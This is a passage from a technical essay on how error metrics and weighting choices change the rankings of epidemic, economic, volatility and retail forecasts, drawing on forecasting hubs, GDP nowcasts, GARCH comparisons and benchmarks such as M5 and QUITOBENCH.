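| Wave | Dates | Lowest MAPE | Static baseline | Models ahead of both baselines |
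| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | July to August 2020 | Columbia_UNC-SurvCon, 14% | 31% | 4 |
| 2 | September 2020 to mid-February 2021 | IQVIA_ACOE-STAN, 5% | 37% | 13 |
| 3 | Mid-February to late July 2021 | USC-SI_kJalpha, 32% | 74% | 32 |
| 4 | Late July 2021 to mid-January 2022 | LANL-GrowthRate, 28% | 47% | 17 |

Over the whole period, the static baseline had a MAPE of 48% and the straight line 54%. About two thirds of the models did worse than the static baseline, and about a third did worse than the straight line.

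IQVIA_ACOE-STAN's 5% score, which also put it first overall, is not comparable with the others. Chharia and colleagues point out that its forecasts covered a short stretch with no turning points, and that it stopped submitting after the second wave. Average WIS also depends on which periods are scored. *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, a study of combined COVID-19 forecasts, notes that a forecaster scored mainly in low-incidence periods will tend to have a lower average WIS, and therefore compares ensembles only on dates they share.

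The baseline's poor result in the third wave is probably partly due to MAPE itself. Cases were falling for much of that wave, and MAPE penalises a late forecast more during a decline than during a rise. This may help explain why 32 models beat both baselines in the third wave but only four did in the first.

The third wave also shows how one model can distort an average of percentages. Four hybrid models, which combine epidemic equations with machine learning or other statistical methods, beat both baselines. But the average MAPE of all hybrid models was 1,421%, so at least one must have had an error of several thousand percent.

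### The same pattern in mpox and in simulated epidemics

*Retrospective evaluation of short-term forecast performance of ensemble sub-epidemic frameworks* (Bleichrodt, Luo and colleagues, 2023) compared 12 models on weekly cases of mpox, a viral disease that spread to many new countries in 2022. The models forecast cases in seven countries and the world as a whole, for nearly the same dates.

While cases were rising, a generalised additive model, which fits a smooth curve to recent weeks, most often had the lowest MSE, MAE and WIS. Around the peak and during the decline, the n-sub-epidemic models, which add together one or two overlapping growth curves, did best on most metrics. Once cases had settled at a low level, the related spatial-wave model, which links up to five successive waves, did best. Overall, the n-sub-epidemic models did best in most places, but metrics in raw cases give little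 weight to weeks with few cases.

The top-ranked model also changed with the metric in some places. For Germany, the spatial-wave model had the lowest MAE at every horizon, but an n-sub-epidemic ensemble had the lowest MSE three and four weeks ahead. For the world total, an n-sub-epidemic ensemble had the lowest MSE and MAE at two to four weeks, but a spatial-wave model had the lowest WIS at most horizons. For the United States, the ranking also depended on the data source. The generalised additive model ranked first on the CDC's figures, while an n-sub-epidemic ensemble ranked first on those of Our World in Data, which assigns cases to dates by a different rule.

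Simulations can separate the effect of an epidemic's phase from the peculiarities of a single outbreak. Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee (2026), in *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data*, tested 14 models on 324 simulated epidemics and found that accuracy depended on how fast the disease was spreading. For forecasts two weeks ahead, an earlier version of the paper (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2025) reports that a model that predicts admissions from past admissions, infections and mobility had an average rank of 2.6 under high transmission but 6.3 under low transmission. A model built on epidemic equations and mobility ranked first under minimal transmission but behind seven others under high transmission.

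That version also contains a reversal with a different cause. Fitting an exponential curve tied for the best average rank on RMSE but was fourth from last on WIS. Its central forecasts were accurate, but its ranges were sometimes far too wide. RMSE ignores the range, so rankings by RMSE and WIS can differ even when both weight every date equally.

The leading model has continued to change in recent seasons. *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (2026) reports that its model beat both the baseline and CMU-TimeSeries, a strong FluSight model, on WIS and MAE in the first five weeks of the 2024–25 US flu season. Admissions later peaked at more than 50,000 a week. An early lead has little effect on an average score computed from raw admissions, but much more on one computed on the log scale.

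Log-scale scores also change which periods look hard to forecast. *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data* (Nash, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) scored forecasts for 13 states after taking logarithms. Scores were worst during the Omicron wave and during the first three months of the pandemic, when reported counts were much lower. On raw counts, Lopez and colleagues found that the hub ensemble's worst WIS came in the early Omicron wave.

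### Should peaks or upswings count for more?

Scores on the natural scale give most weight to places and times with many cases. Johannes Bracher and colleagues, whose 2021 paper on interval scores Bosse and colleagues cite, argue that a score should do this because those places and times matter most for public health. A hospital has a fixed number of beds and staff, so if it expects 400 admissions and gets 800, it has to find 400 more beds. Expecting 10 patients and getting 20 rarely requires any change of plan. The log scale treats these two errors as equal.

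The main argument for the log scale is that public health officials often have to make decisions before an epidemic peaks. They may most want to know whether a low number is about to rise, and a forecaster who misses every such rise can still rank highly on a natural-scale average. The log scale also keeps a few large countries from dominating the ranking and makes the ranking less sensitive to outliers. Its weakness is that relative errors are unreliable at very low counts, where chance alone can double the number of cases.

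Kennedy, Ferguson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of short-term multi-target respiratory forecasts over winter 2024-25 in England*, tested whether the same forecasts can serve both policy makers and managers of beds and staff. They evaluated the UK Health Security Agency's two-week forecasts of flu and COVID-19 hospital admissions. For managers, they scored forecasts of admissions per head of population with WIS. For policy makers, they scored the forecast probabilities that admissions would rise by at least 20%, fall by at least 20% or stay in between.

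They compared the ensemble that the agency had actually used with every possible combination of three of its models, rebuilt after the season. For flu in England as a whole, the agency's ensemble was 47% better than these combinations at forecasting the number of admissions. At forecasting the direction of the trend, its flu ensembles were on average 22% worse. Its COVID-19 ensembles were 43% worse on admissions and 280% worse on the trend. The rebuilt combinations had the advantage of using the final versions of the models and revised data, but that can't explain why the flu result reversed between the two scores. The admissions score also averaged all 14 days of each forecast, while the trend score used only the last day.

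Bosse and colleagues recommend reporting scores on more than one scale, and suggest that users could combine them with explicit weights. In 2022–23, FluSight added a separate experimental target for which teams forecast the probability that admissions would increase or decrease, so that a forecaster could get credit for predicting a turn without also predicting its size.

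## How much do recessions and market turmoil decide the ranking of economic forecasts?

Economic forecasters may wait ten years for a recession, so a typical test period contains a long run of calm quarters and a few turbulent ones. Those few can decide a ranking by squared error. The average squared error doesn't show whether this has happened, but a running total of the squared errors does.

### The cumulative loss difference

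The sum $D$ from the first section adds up A's loss minus B's loss over the whole test period. The cumulative loss difference stops that sum at each date in turn:

$$C_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\left[L(f^A_i, y_i) - L(f^B_i, y_i)\right].$$

The final value of $C_t$ is $D$. A value below zero means that A has the lower total loss so far. The change in $C_t$ between two dates shows which forecaster did better in that period, whatever happened before it.

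In the 24-week example, the path for squared error falls by 625 in each of the 18 calm weeks, then jumps by 378,000 towards B in the six turbulent weeks.

| After week | Squared | Absolute | Percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −625 | −25 | −25 |
| 18 | −11,250 | −450 | −450 |
| 19 | −2,850 | −390 | −420 |
| 20 | +30,750 | −270 | −390 |
| 21 | +165,150 | −30 | −360 |
| 22 | +318,750 | +290 | −280 |
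| 23 | +357,150 | +450 | −200 |
| 24 | +366,750 | +530 | −120 |

On a graph, the squared-error path would look nearly flat until the jump, since the calm phase takes up only 3% of the jump's height. The path crosses zero in week 20 for squared error, in week 22 for absolute error, and never for percentage error. A test that ended in week 19 would have put A ahead on all three metrics.

Ivo Welch and Amit Goyal introduced this running total in a 2008 study of stock return forecasts. Boriss Siliverstovs has since applied it to forecasts of economic growth, and explains how to read its path in *Assessing Nowcast Accuracy of US GDP Growth in Real Time* (2019). A steady slope means that one model is slightly but consistently better, a level stretch means that neither is better, and a sudden jump marks a date when the two losses were unusually far apart.

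Siliverstovs (2021), in *Gauging the Effect of Influential Observations on Measures of Relative Forecast Accuracy*, adds a version that sorts the dates by the gap between the two forecasts' losses, smallest first, and recalculates the ratio of the two MSEs as it adds dates. In the 24-week example, A's MSE is zero over the calm weeks. Adding week 19, the turbulent week with the smallest gap, still leaves it 22% below B's. Adding week 24 as well puts it 51% above B's, so A loses its lead on squared error.

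### Expansions and recessions in US GDP growth

Scoring expansions and recessions separately goes back to a 2013 handbook chapter by Marcelle Chauvet and Simon Potter. They compared forecasts of US GDP growth from 1992 to 2010, including those from several complex economic models and a survey of professional forecasters. Errors were larger in recessions. In expansions, neither the models nor the professionals did noticeably better than a simple autoregression, which predicts growth from its own last two values.

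Siliverstovs (2019) repeated the exercise on a model that Carriero, Clark and Marcellino published in 2015, which forecasts GDP growth from monthly indicators such as employment, retail sales and share prices. The test period runs from 1985 to the third quarter of 2011 and has 107 quarters, 14 of which the National Bureau of Economic Research counts as US recession quarters. The table gives the RMSE, in percentage points of growth, of forecasts made just after each quarter ended, before the official figure came out.

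| Quarters | Number | Autoregression | Model with 5 indicators | Model with 12 indicators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 107 | 2.07 | 1.61 | 1.62 |
| Expansion | 93 | 1.69 | 1.57 | 1.63 |
| Recession | 14 | 3.72 | 1.84 | 1.56 |

Over the whole period, the indicators cut the RMSE by 22% or 23%. The five-indicator model cut it by 7% in expansions and 51% in recessions, and the twelve-indicator model cut it by 3.5% and 58%. The published figures imply that the 14 recession quarters, 13% of the sample, account for about 80% of the total reduction in squared error with five indicators and 90% with twelve. For forecasts made earlier, during the quarter itself, the gain in expansions was close to zero.

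A model's lead can also come from calm quarters and reverse in recessions. Siliverstovs compared two versions of the five-indicator model that forecast a full probability distribution, one with constant uncertainty and one with uncertainty that changes over time. The score was the negative logarithm of the probability density that the forecast gave to the outcome, so lower is better. For the earliest forecasts, the version with changing uncertainty was better by 0.19 on average, but this combined a 0.30 advantage in expansions with a 0.48 disadvantage in recessions. The economy had become steadier since the mid-1980s, so the constant-uncertainty version gave ranges that were too wide for normal quarters. The wider ranges helped in the last quarter of 2008, when growth fell far outside its usual range.

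### The New York Fed's nowcast

A nowcast is a forecast of the current quarter, or of one that has just ended, made before the first official estimate. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York update theirs weekly. They have published it live since 2016 and reconstructed it for 2002–2015 from the data available at the time.

Siliverstovs (2021), in *New York FED Staff Nowcasts and Reality*, compared these nowcasts with the historical mean, which predicts that growth will equal its average since 1970. The comparison covers 74 quarters from 2002 to mid-2020, with 21 weekly nowcasts for each. Sixty-five of the quarters fall in expansions, seven in the 2007–09 recession and two in the pandemic recession. The table shows how far the nowcast's MSE was above or below the historical mean's.

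| Weeks before first GDP estimate | Expansions | 2007–09 recession | All quarters to end of 2019 | All quarters to mid-2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | +72% | −23% | +17% | −5% |
| 10 | +28% | −73% | −31% | −82% |
| 0 | −2% | −92% | −55% | −69% |

In expansions, the nowcast was less accurate than the historical mean until about four weeks before the first estimate, and about as accurate after that. Its overall lead in the final week, which was 55% even excluding the pandemic, came almost entirely from seven quarters.

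The same problem affects the choice of baseline. In Siliverstovs's tests, the simple autoregression had a lower MSE than the historical mean over the full period, but its MSE was up to 19% higher in expansions. A researcher who chose the baseline with the lower overall MSE would therefore have chosen the one that is easier to beat in most quarters.

### What the quarters of 2020 did to the scores

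In the second quarter of 2020, US GDP fell at an annual rate of 31.7%. That quarter alone reversed the ranking of forecasts made 20 weeks ahead, and we can work out how from the published averages.

At the end of 2019, after 18 years, the historical mean's cumulative squared error was about 57 squared percentage points lower than the nowcast's. The nowcasts from early March 2020 did not predict a severe recession, so both forecasts missed the second quarter by more than 30 points, the nowcast by only about two points less. Squared error multiplies that gap by the sum of the two misses, so the quarter moved the total by about 145 squared points towards the nowcast, more than twice the historical mean's lead. Under absolute error, the same quarter would have moved the total by about two points.

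The quarter also distorted comparisons between early and late nowcasts. Up to 2019, the nowcast's MSE fell from 5.6 to 2.2 as more data arrived. With 2020 included, it was lowest seven weeks before the first estimate (3.7) and rose to 6.8 in the final week, which could suggest that the model gets worse as it receives more data. The nowcasts from mid-April and May had come very close to the outcome, and later ones were too optimistic.

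Siliverstovs (2021) does a similar exercise for the euro area in *The Bewildering Effects of COVID-19 and Other Recessions on Forecast Accuracy Measurements*. Over 59 quarters, from 2006 to the third quarter of 2020, the paper compares a model using five monthly indicators with the historical mean. The recessions include the European debt crisis of 2011–13. The MSEs are for non-annualised quarterly growth.

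| Quarters | Historical mean | Indicator model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expansions | 0.066 | 0.088 |
| Recessions before 2020 | 2.146 | 0.577 |
| Recessions including 2020 | 24.482 | 9.030 |

Before the pandemic, the historical mean's MSE was 32.5 times as high in recessions as in expansions. Adding three quarters of 2020 raised that ratio to 371 and raised the indicator model's ratio from 6.6 to 103.

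The model's MSE was 61% below that of the historical mean before 2020 and about 62% below it afterwards (calculated from the table). But the three pandemic quarters now supply about 92% of each forecaster's total squared error, so the 62% figure mostly reflects those quarters. Siliverstovs calls recessions a "bonanza for forecasters" and notes that without them nobody would have considered using the indicator model.

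### The same split on 216 series

The pattern might be specific to GDP growth, so *Recessions as Breadwinner for Forecasters State-Dependent Evaluation of Predictive Ability* (Siliverstovs and Wochner, 2020) examines 216 quarterly US series, including employment, prices, interest rates and housing. It compares an autoregression with a factor model, which condenses many series into a few common movements and uses those to forecast each one. The forecasts cover 1985 to mid-2018. The table shows the share of series on which the factor model had the lower RMSE.

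| Forecast horizon | Whole period | Expansions | Recessions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One quarter | 49.5% | 38.9% | 62.0% |
| Two quarters | 45.8% | 25.0% | 63.0% |
| Four quarters | 47.7% | 24.5% | 69.4% |

The two methods look about equally accurate over the whole period. But for about 45% of the series, the factor model was more accurate in recessions and less accurate in expansions. It was more accurate in both phases for about 20% of the series and less accurate in both for about 30%. Its advantage was clearest for output and employment. It did poorly on share prices and consumer prices, and tended to be less accurate in both phases for exchange rates.

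These results probably understate the effect of extreme quarters, because Siliverstovs and Wochner replaced outliers with typical recent values before forecasting. But the 216 series all passed through the same three recessions, so they aren't 216 independent tests.

### QLIKE and forecasts of volatility

Financial markets also have calm and turbulent phases. Forecasters there predict the variance of returns, which measures how widely prices swing, and banks use these forecasts to set risk limits. Nobody can observe a day's variance directly, so evaluators estimate it. The simplest estimate is the squared daily return, which is right on average but very noisy. Realised variance, the sum of squared returns over short intervals within the day, is more precise.

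Volatility researchers often score forecasts with QLIKE (short for quasi-likelihood):

$$L(f_t, y_t) = \frac{y_t}{f_t} - \ln\frac{y_t}{f_t} - 1.$$

QLIKE depends only on the ratio of the forecast to the outcome and is zero when the two are equal. A forecast of half the actual variance has a QLIKE of 0.31 on any day, but its squared error is 0.25 when the variance is 1 and 625 when the variance is 50. If forecasters are off by similar ratios at all times, crisis days dominate the average squared error but count about the same as other days in QLIKE. Forecasting the mean minimizes the expected value of both losses, so a forecaster can report the same number for both.

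QLIKE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the variance is 100 and the forecast is 25, QLIKE is 1.61. If the variance is 25 and the forecast is 100, QLIKE is 0.64, although the squared error is the same. QLIKE therefore penalizes a forecast that stays low when a crisis starts more than one that stays high after it ends, while MAPE does the reverse.

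Large misses can still decide the ranking when a metric weights every level equally. In the 24-week example, QLIKE averages 0.063 for A and 0.021 for B. B leads, as it does on squared log error, because one miss by a factor of two adds far more to the average than several misses by a factor of 1.25.

### Volatility forecasts in calm markets and in 2008

Brownlees, Engle and Kelly (2011), in *A practical guide to volatility forecasting through calm and storm*, compared five models of the GARCH family. These models forecast tomorrow's variance from today's forecast, today's squared return and a long-run level. Gneiting's simulated asset value behaved the same way. Most of the five are asymmetric, meaning they raise the forecast more after a fall in prices than after an equal rise. The test period, 2001 to 2008, included a quiet spell from about 2003 to 2007 and the crisis of autumn 2008.

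Squared error gives a crisis much more weight than QLIKE does, as the losses in Brownlees, Engle and Kelly's *Online Appendix* show. For one-day-ahead GARCH forecasts of the S&P 500, scored against realised variance, the average squared error was 4.4 over the eight years and 102.6 from September to December 2008. Those four months were a twenty-fourth of the period but supplied nearly all of the squared loss. Average QLIKE was 0.27 over the eight years and 0.34 in those four months, which supplied about 5% of the total QLIKE loss.

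Despite this, the two metrics mostly agreed on the S&P 500. Brownlees and colleagues conclude that the choice between them did not change the rankings over the eight years, and that asymmetric models did best at short horizons. One of these models, TARCH, also tended to be the most accurate in the crisis. But the researchers describe the squared-error results for autumn 2008 as much more confused, and the metrics disagreed sharply at one month ahead. The table scores those forecasts against realised variance.

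| Model | QLIKE, autumn 2008 | MSE, autumn 2008 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| TARCH | 1.38 | 178.3 |
| APARCH | 1.55 | 164.6 |
| GARCH | 1.63 | 193.3 |
| NGARCH | 1.70 | 156.2 |
| Average of the last 60 days | 1.88 | 176.2 |
| EGARCH | 1.95 | 147.6 |

EGARCH, another asymmetric model, came last on QLIKE and first on MSE. This may be because its forecasts were too low as the crisis began, which QLIKE penalises heavily, and then overshot less as markets calmed. The appendix doesn't report the direction of the errors, so this is a guess.

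Four months also provide only about four separate month-ahead tests, because the forecast periods overlap. The reversal depends on which proxy is used for the true variance. TARCH was best and EGARCH worst on both metrics when forecasts were scored against squared daily returns.

The crisis still affected the eight-year averages. EGARCH had a month-ahead MSE of 6.1 against GARCH's 8.0, and almost all of that gap came from autumn 2008. Their QLIKE scores were nearly equal, at 0.413 and 0.414. For exchange rates, EGARCH's ranking still reversed between the two metrics in the eight-year average, even with squared returns as the volatility proxy. At one month ahead, it had the highest QLIKE of the five models (2.23, against 2.13 or 2.14 for the others) but the second-lowest MSE.

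A newer comparison, *Linear and nonlinear econometric models against machine learning models* (Kilic, 2025), a Federal Reserve Board staff paper revised in August 2026, found more agreement. Kilic forecast the realised volatility of the S&P 500 from 2006 onward and of 40 individual shares from 2015 to 2025, and scored every model by MSE, MAE and QLIKE. The S&P 500 test period includes the 2008 crisis, the pandemic and the interest-rate rises that followed.

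A model that switches between hidden calm and turbulent regimes performed best at one day ahead. At 22 trading days, ARFIMA, a model in which the effect of a shock fades very slowly, generally performed best. Both results held on all three metrics. The order of these two models varied noticeably only at five days, when it depended on the metric and on the stretch of data used for fitting.

### Is a lead earned in crises worth having?

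One argument favors choosing the model whose lead comes from a crisis, because governments and central banks need accurate forecasts most when the economy is contracting. In calm quarters there is little to predict beyond average growth, and the more elaborate model is only slightly less accurate. Ten weeks before the first estimate, the New York Fed's nowcast had an RMSE about 0.2 percentage points higher than the historical mean's in expansions, but 2.6 points lower in the 2007–09 recession. Siliverstovs acknowledges this argument and warns that a full-period average makes a model look worse in recessions than it is.

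The opposing reading starts from the number of episodes. A lead that rests on two or three recessions may reflect what those recessions had in common with the model's indicators, and the next one may start differently. It also says little about ordinary use. A firm that plans its stock levels in a normal year would have done better with the historical mean than with an early nowcast, whatever the overall MSE suggested. Nor can the firm simply switch models when a recession begins, because nobody knows the phase for certain while forecasting. (Scoring only the quarters that turned out badly raises problems of its own.)

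The second quarter of 2020 supports both readings, depending on the date of the forecast. Ten weeks before the first estimate, the nowcast was close to the actual fall, which the historical mean missed by about 35 points, so its advantage was real and valuable. Twenty weeks before, neither had foreseen the collapse, but the nowcast's error was two points smaller, which was enough to put it ahead over 18 years of data. The cumulative loss difference jumps in both cases, so the jump shows which quarter to examine, but only the forecast itself can show whether the lead reflects skill.

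The two readings sometimes recommend the same model. In the week of the first estimate, the nowcast matched the historical mean in expansions and had an MSE 92% lower in the 2007–09 recession, so choosing it did not reduce accuracy in either period. The readings conflict at longer horizons, where smaller errors in recessions come with larger errors in most quarters. There the choice depends on how much more a miss matters in a recession than in a normal quarter. Squared error sets that weight by the size of the miss, so a miss ten times as large counts a hundred times as much.

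## How often does the metric change the winner in large comparisons?

Most of the comparisons so far involved a few series that went through a crisis. Competitions and benchmarks give a better idea of how common ranking reversals are, because they score many methods on hundreds or thousands of mostly uneventful series. The reported frequency of reversals ranges from almost never to nearly half the time. Much of that spread arises because some studies change only the loss, others change how much each series or date counts, and one changes whether the methods forecast single customers or a whole market.

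### Scaled errors

Averaging raw errors across series gives most weight to the largest series. Suppose a shop sells one product in the thousands and nine others in small quantities. Method P misses by 1,000 units on the large product and by 10 on each small one, while method Q misses by 900 and 20. Q has the lower average error (108 against 109), although P's errors are half as large on nine of the ten products.

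Scaled errors, which Hyndman and Koehler proposed in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, divide each method's error by the error of a simple baseline on the same series. For MASE (mean absolute scaled error), the divisor is

$$a = \frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-m}|, \qquad \text{MASE} = \frac{\text{MAE}}{a},$$

where $T$ is the number of dates before the test period and $m$ is the length of the season (12 for monthly data, 1 if there is no season). The divisor is the average error that a forecaster would have made in the past by repeating the value from one season earlier. RMSSE (root mean squared scaled error) does the same with squared errors and takes the square root at the end. If the baseline missed by 1,000 on the shop's large product and by 20 on the small ones, P's average MASE is 0.55 and Q's is 0.99.

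MASE and RMSSE divide every method's error by the same number, so on a single series MASE ranks methods as MAE does, and RMSSE ranks them as RMSE does. In the 24-week example, if an identical wave had occurred in the preceding 24 weeks, A would have a MASE of 1, because A is the baseline, and B would have 0.62. If the earlier weeks had all been 100, the baseline would have made no errors, so the divisor would be zero and MASE would be undefined.

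A divisor close to zero can also inflate a method's average error. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) compared 13 methods on data published after the newest of their pretrained models. One almost constant series out of 47, the hydropower output of a Danish region that has no hydropower, raised the average MASE of two neural networks on the electricity data to around a million. The paper also ranked the methods on each series and averaged the ranks, which led to the same conclusion with or without the faulty series.

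Average ranks ignore how far apart the methods are, so they can favour a different winner than mean errors do. With the faulty series removed, the method with the lowest mean MASE did not have the best average rank in three of the seven groups of data. The gaps in average rank were small, between 0.05 and 0.35 of a place. In one of those three groups, daily exchange rates, the tests found no difference between any of the 13 methods.

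Some benchmarks instead divide each method's error on a dataset by a baseline's and take the geometric mean of the ratios. *It's TIME* (2026) explains that a method with half the baseline's error on one dataset and double on another should score the same as the baseline. The geometric mean of 0.5 and 2 is 1, but the ordinary mean is 1.25. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, report both this kind of average and the share of head-to-head comparisons that each model wins. Across 100 forecasting tasks scored by MASE, the pretrained model Chronos-2 leads on both. TiRex ranks second on wins, with 77.0% against 76.1% for TimesFM-2.5, but TimesFM-2.5 ranks second on average error reduction, with 30.2% against 30.0% for TiRex.

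Scaling a metric doesn't change which forecast minimises it, so MASE, like MAE, favours all-zero forecasts for products that rarely sell. *On Forecast Stability* (2023) gives this as the reason the M5 competition, which asked entrants to forecast sales at ten Walmart stores, used a version of RMSSE.

### Five series out of 1,001

The best-known dispute about metrics in a large comparison began with the M-competition, whose results Spyros Makridakis and colleagues published in 1982, before scaled errors existed. The competition compared 21 methods on up to 1,001 economic series using several accuracy measures. According to Makridakis (1983), in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, the paper offered little interpretation, partly deliberately.

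Armstrong and Collopy (1992), in *Error Measures For Generalizing About Forecasting Methods*, recount that Arnold Zellner declared a Bayesian method the most accurate in 1986 because it had the lowest RMSE. Two years later, Chris Chatfield re-examined the data and found that five of the 1,001 series largely determined the RMSE rankings. Makridakis and Robert Fildes similarly concluded in *Forecasting and loss functions* that good MSE performance in the competition came solely from a small number of series, because of their scale.

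Five series with errors 100 times as large as the rest would account for 98% of the total squared error.

### How much of the disagreement is luck

Armstrong and Collopy then tested whether each measure ranks forecasting methods the same way on different samples of series. They took 90 annual and 101 quarterly series from the M-competition, divided each set into five groups of about 20, and ranked 11 to 13 methods within each group. They compared the rankings with the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones.

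Three of the six measures use the relative absolute error, which is a method's absolute error divided by the absolute error of simply repeating the last value. If the last value was 105, the method forecasts 120 and the actual value is 115, the relative error is 5/10, or 0.5. The table shows the average correlation between groups.

| Measure | How it combines series | Agreement between groups |
| --- | --- | --- |
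| RMSE | Root of the mean squared error, unscaled | 0.20 |
| MdAPE | Median absolute percentage error | 0.40 |
| MAPE | Mean absolute percentage error | 0.50 |
| GMRAE | Geometric mean of relative errors | 0.53 |
| MdRAE | Median of relative errors | 0.58 |
| Percent Better | Share of series on which the method beats the last value | 0.70 |

For annual forecasts one year ahead, Armstrong and Collopy calculate that RMSE would need 170 series, and MAPE 49, to be as dependable as Percent Better is with 18. Percent Better is consistent because it ignores the size of the errors, and its ranking agreed less closely with the consensus of all six measures than most of the other rankings did.

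They also found that, on 18 annual series, the rankings from two metrics had an average correlation of only 0.34, and RMSE and MdRAE tended to rank methods in opposite orders (−0.31). On all 90 series, the average rose to 0.68, and the correlation between RMSE and MdRAE rose to 0.79. Much of the disagreement on the 18 series therefore came from the small sample, which fits Cerqueira's claim that most metrics agree on large samples. Some disagreement remained, though, as the correlation between RMSE and MAPE rose only from 0.44 to 0.51.

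In their large study, *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, Koutsandreas and colleagues found only small discrepancies between measures. Agreement was closest within a family, such as between two percentage measures or two scaled ones. They ranked the methods on each series before averaging, which avoids the problem Chatfield identified, where a few large series decide the result. The remaining effect, from changing the loss within each series, is smaller.

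### Squared against absolute error in ten models

*QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also ranks before averaging but finds larger changes. It tested ten models on 1,290 series of traffic to applications run by Alipay, a Chinese payment company. Each model forecast every series in 18 set-ups that differed in history length, forecast length and whether related series were available. Five models were neural networks trained on Alipay data, three were pretrained models used without further training, and two were simple baselines.

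The orders by MAE and MSE had a correlation of 0.73. The published averages also allow a third ordering, by mean MAE instead of average rank.

| Model | Type | By average MAE rank | By average MSE rank | By mean MAE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CrossFormer | Trained | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| PatchTST | Trained | 4 | 2 | 2 |
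| TiRex | Pretrained | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| iTransformer | Trained | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| TSMixer | Trained | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| DLinear | Trained | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Exponential smoothing | Baseline | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Seasonal naive | Baseline | 10 | 10 | 9 |

CrossFormer wins under all three metrics, and the bottom three models stay at the bottom. In between, eight of the 45 pairs of models swap places when MSE replaces MAE. In all eight, a pretrained model ranks above a specially trained one under MAE but below it under MSE. The choice between MAE and MSE therefore changes whether pretrained models appear to beat specially trained ones, even though the overall winner is the same.

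Xue and colleagues attribute the shifts to MSE's sensitivity to large errors. The last column supports this, because averaging the MAEs instead of the ranks produces almost the same reordering without squaring the errors. The pretrained models were often slightly more accurate, but on some series they were much less accurate. On predictable series with a strong trend and weak seasonality, their mean MAE was about 0.35, against about 0.19 for the best four trained models.

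Averaging can make a baseline the winner. On unpredictable series with a strong trend, the hardest group, exponential smoothing had the lowest mean MAE (0.39, against 0.60 for CrossFormer). But its average rank among the ten models was 8.9, against 2.6 for CrossFormer. This suggests that a few very large errors raised the other models' averages.

The winner changed more often on individual series. The model with the lowest MAE also had the lowest MSE in only 54.4% of cases, where a case is one series in one set-up. Several models often have nearly equal errors on a single series, so a small change in how errors are weighted can change the winner. Averaging over many series removes most of these changes. The two metrics agreed best on some of the predictable series (a correlation of up to 0.98) and worst on unpredictable, strongly seasonal series with a trend (0.44).

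### Changing the weight of each series

The M5 data show how the effect of the loss on rankings compares with the effect of the weights given to different series. *A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues, 2021) ranked the 50 best entries by nine measures. The official measure was RMSSE weighted by the dollar value of sales and averaged over 12 levels of detail, from single products in single stores up to total sales.

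| Measures compared | What changes | Rank correlation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MASE and RMSSE | Absolute to squared error | 0.94 |
| Price-weighted MASE and price-weighted RMSSE | Absolute to squared error | 0.93 |
| MASE and price-weighted MASE | Weight of each series | 0.76 |
| RMSSE and price-weighted RMSSE | Weight of each series | 0.73 |
| MAE and price-weighted MAE | Weight of each series, without scaling | 0.26 |

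Squaring the errors barely changed the order, but weighting by price changed it a good deal. Hewamalage and colleagues caution that these correlations are less reliable for measures whose rankings are themselves unstable. The official measure was unstable. When they repeatedly split the products into two random halves, its rankings on the two halves had an average correlation of 0.56 for the top 50 and 0.29 for the top five. Between the first and last 14 days of the test period, the correlation was −0.14, although the later days were also harder to forecast because they were further ahead.

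When they instead pooled all the series with equal weight, MASE and RMSSE each gave almost identical rankings on the two halves (0.96 or higher). Armstrong and Collopy's RMSE may therefore have been unreliable mainly because it was unscaled, rather than because it squares errors. But equal weights give the few series for whole stores and regions almost no influence, and a retailer may care about those most.

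### Changing the weight of each date

The weights in a comparison can also change unintentionally when series have observations at irregular times, as the records of intensive-care patients do. An ordinary MSE counts every observation equally, so periods with many observations dominate the score.

If the health agency in the 24-week example had published only three of the 18 calm weeks but all six turbulent ones, B would win on MAPE, with 21.7% against A's 50%. Weighting each calm observation by the six weeks it represents restores the original scores, and A wins again.

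Li, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond MSE*, apply this correction to squared error. They estimate the density of observations around each date and divide that date's loss by it, so that every unit of time counts about equally. They first tested it on data where they knew the complete series, with 90% of the test dates drawn from a cluster near the beginning. On both datasets reported in detail, the time-weighted score ranked five models in the same order as their true errors, while ordinary MSE did not.

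They then scored 11 models on eight real datasets, using identical forecasts for both measures. At least one pair of models changed order on five of the eight datasets. Those five had 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1 reversed pairs, for a total of 11 out of 440 possible pairs (2.5%). Reversals therefore appear much more common when counted by dataset than by pair. The best model changed on two datasets, and in both cases its lead was less than 2% under either score. No complete record exists for the real datasets, so they can't be used to tell which of the two rankings is closer to the truth.

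### Changing what the methods forecast

Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, found a much larger reversal, but the error metric did not cause it. They work for Field Nation, a marketplace where companies hire technicians for on-site jobs, and they forecast the monthly value of completed work up to six months ahead. They scored 24 methods and one textbook reference method on the 1,887 customers with enough history. Field Nation's own method takes the value from the same month last year and adjusts it for recent momentum.

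On the market total, this method came second of 19, and no other method was significantly better. On individual customers it came 23rd of 25, and 19 methods were significantly better. The two comparisons also differed in their methods, forecast dates and error measures, so Islam and Mohammed tested each difference separately. (The total was originally ranked on weighted MAPE and the customers on RMSSE.)

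| Comparison | Rank on the total | Rank per customer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Same 19 methods, same eight starting dates | 2nd of 19 | 17th of 19 |
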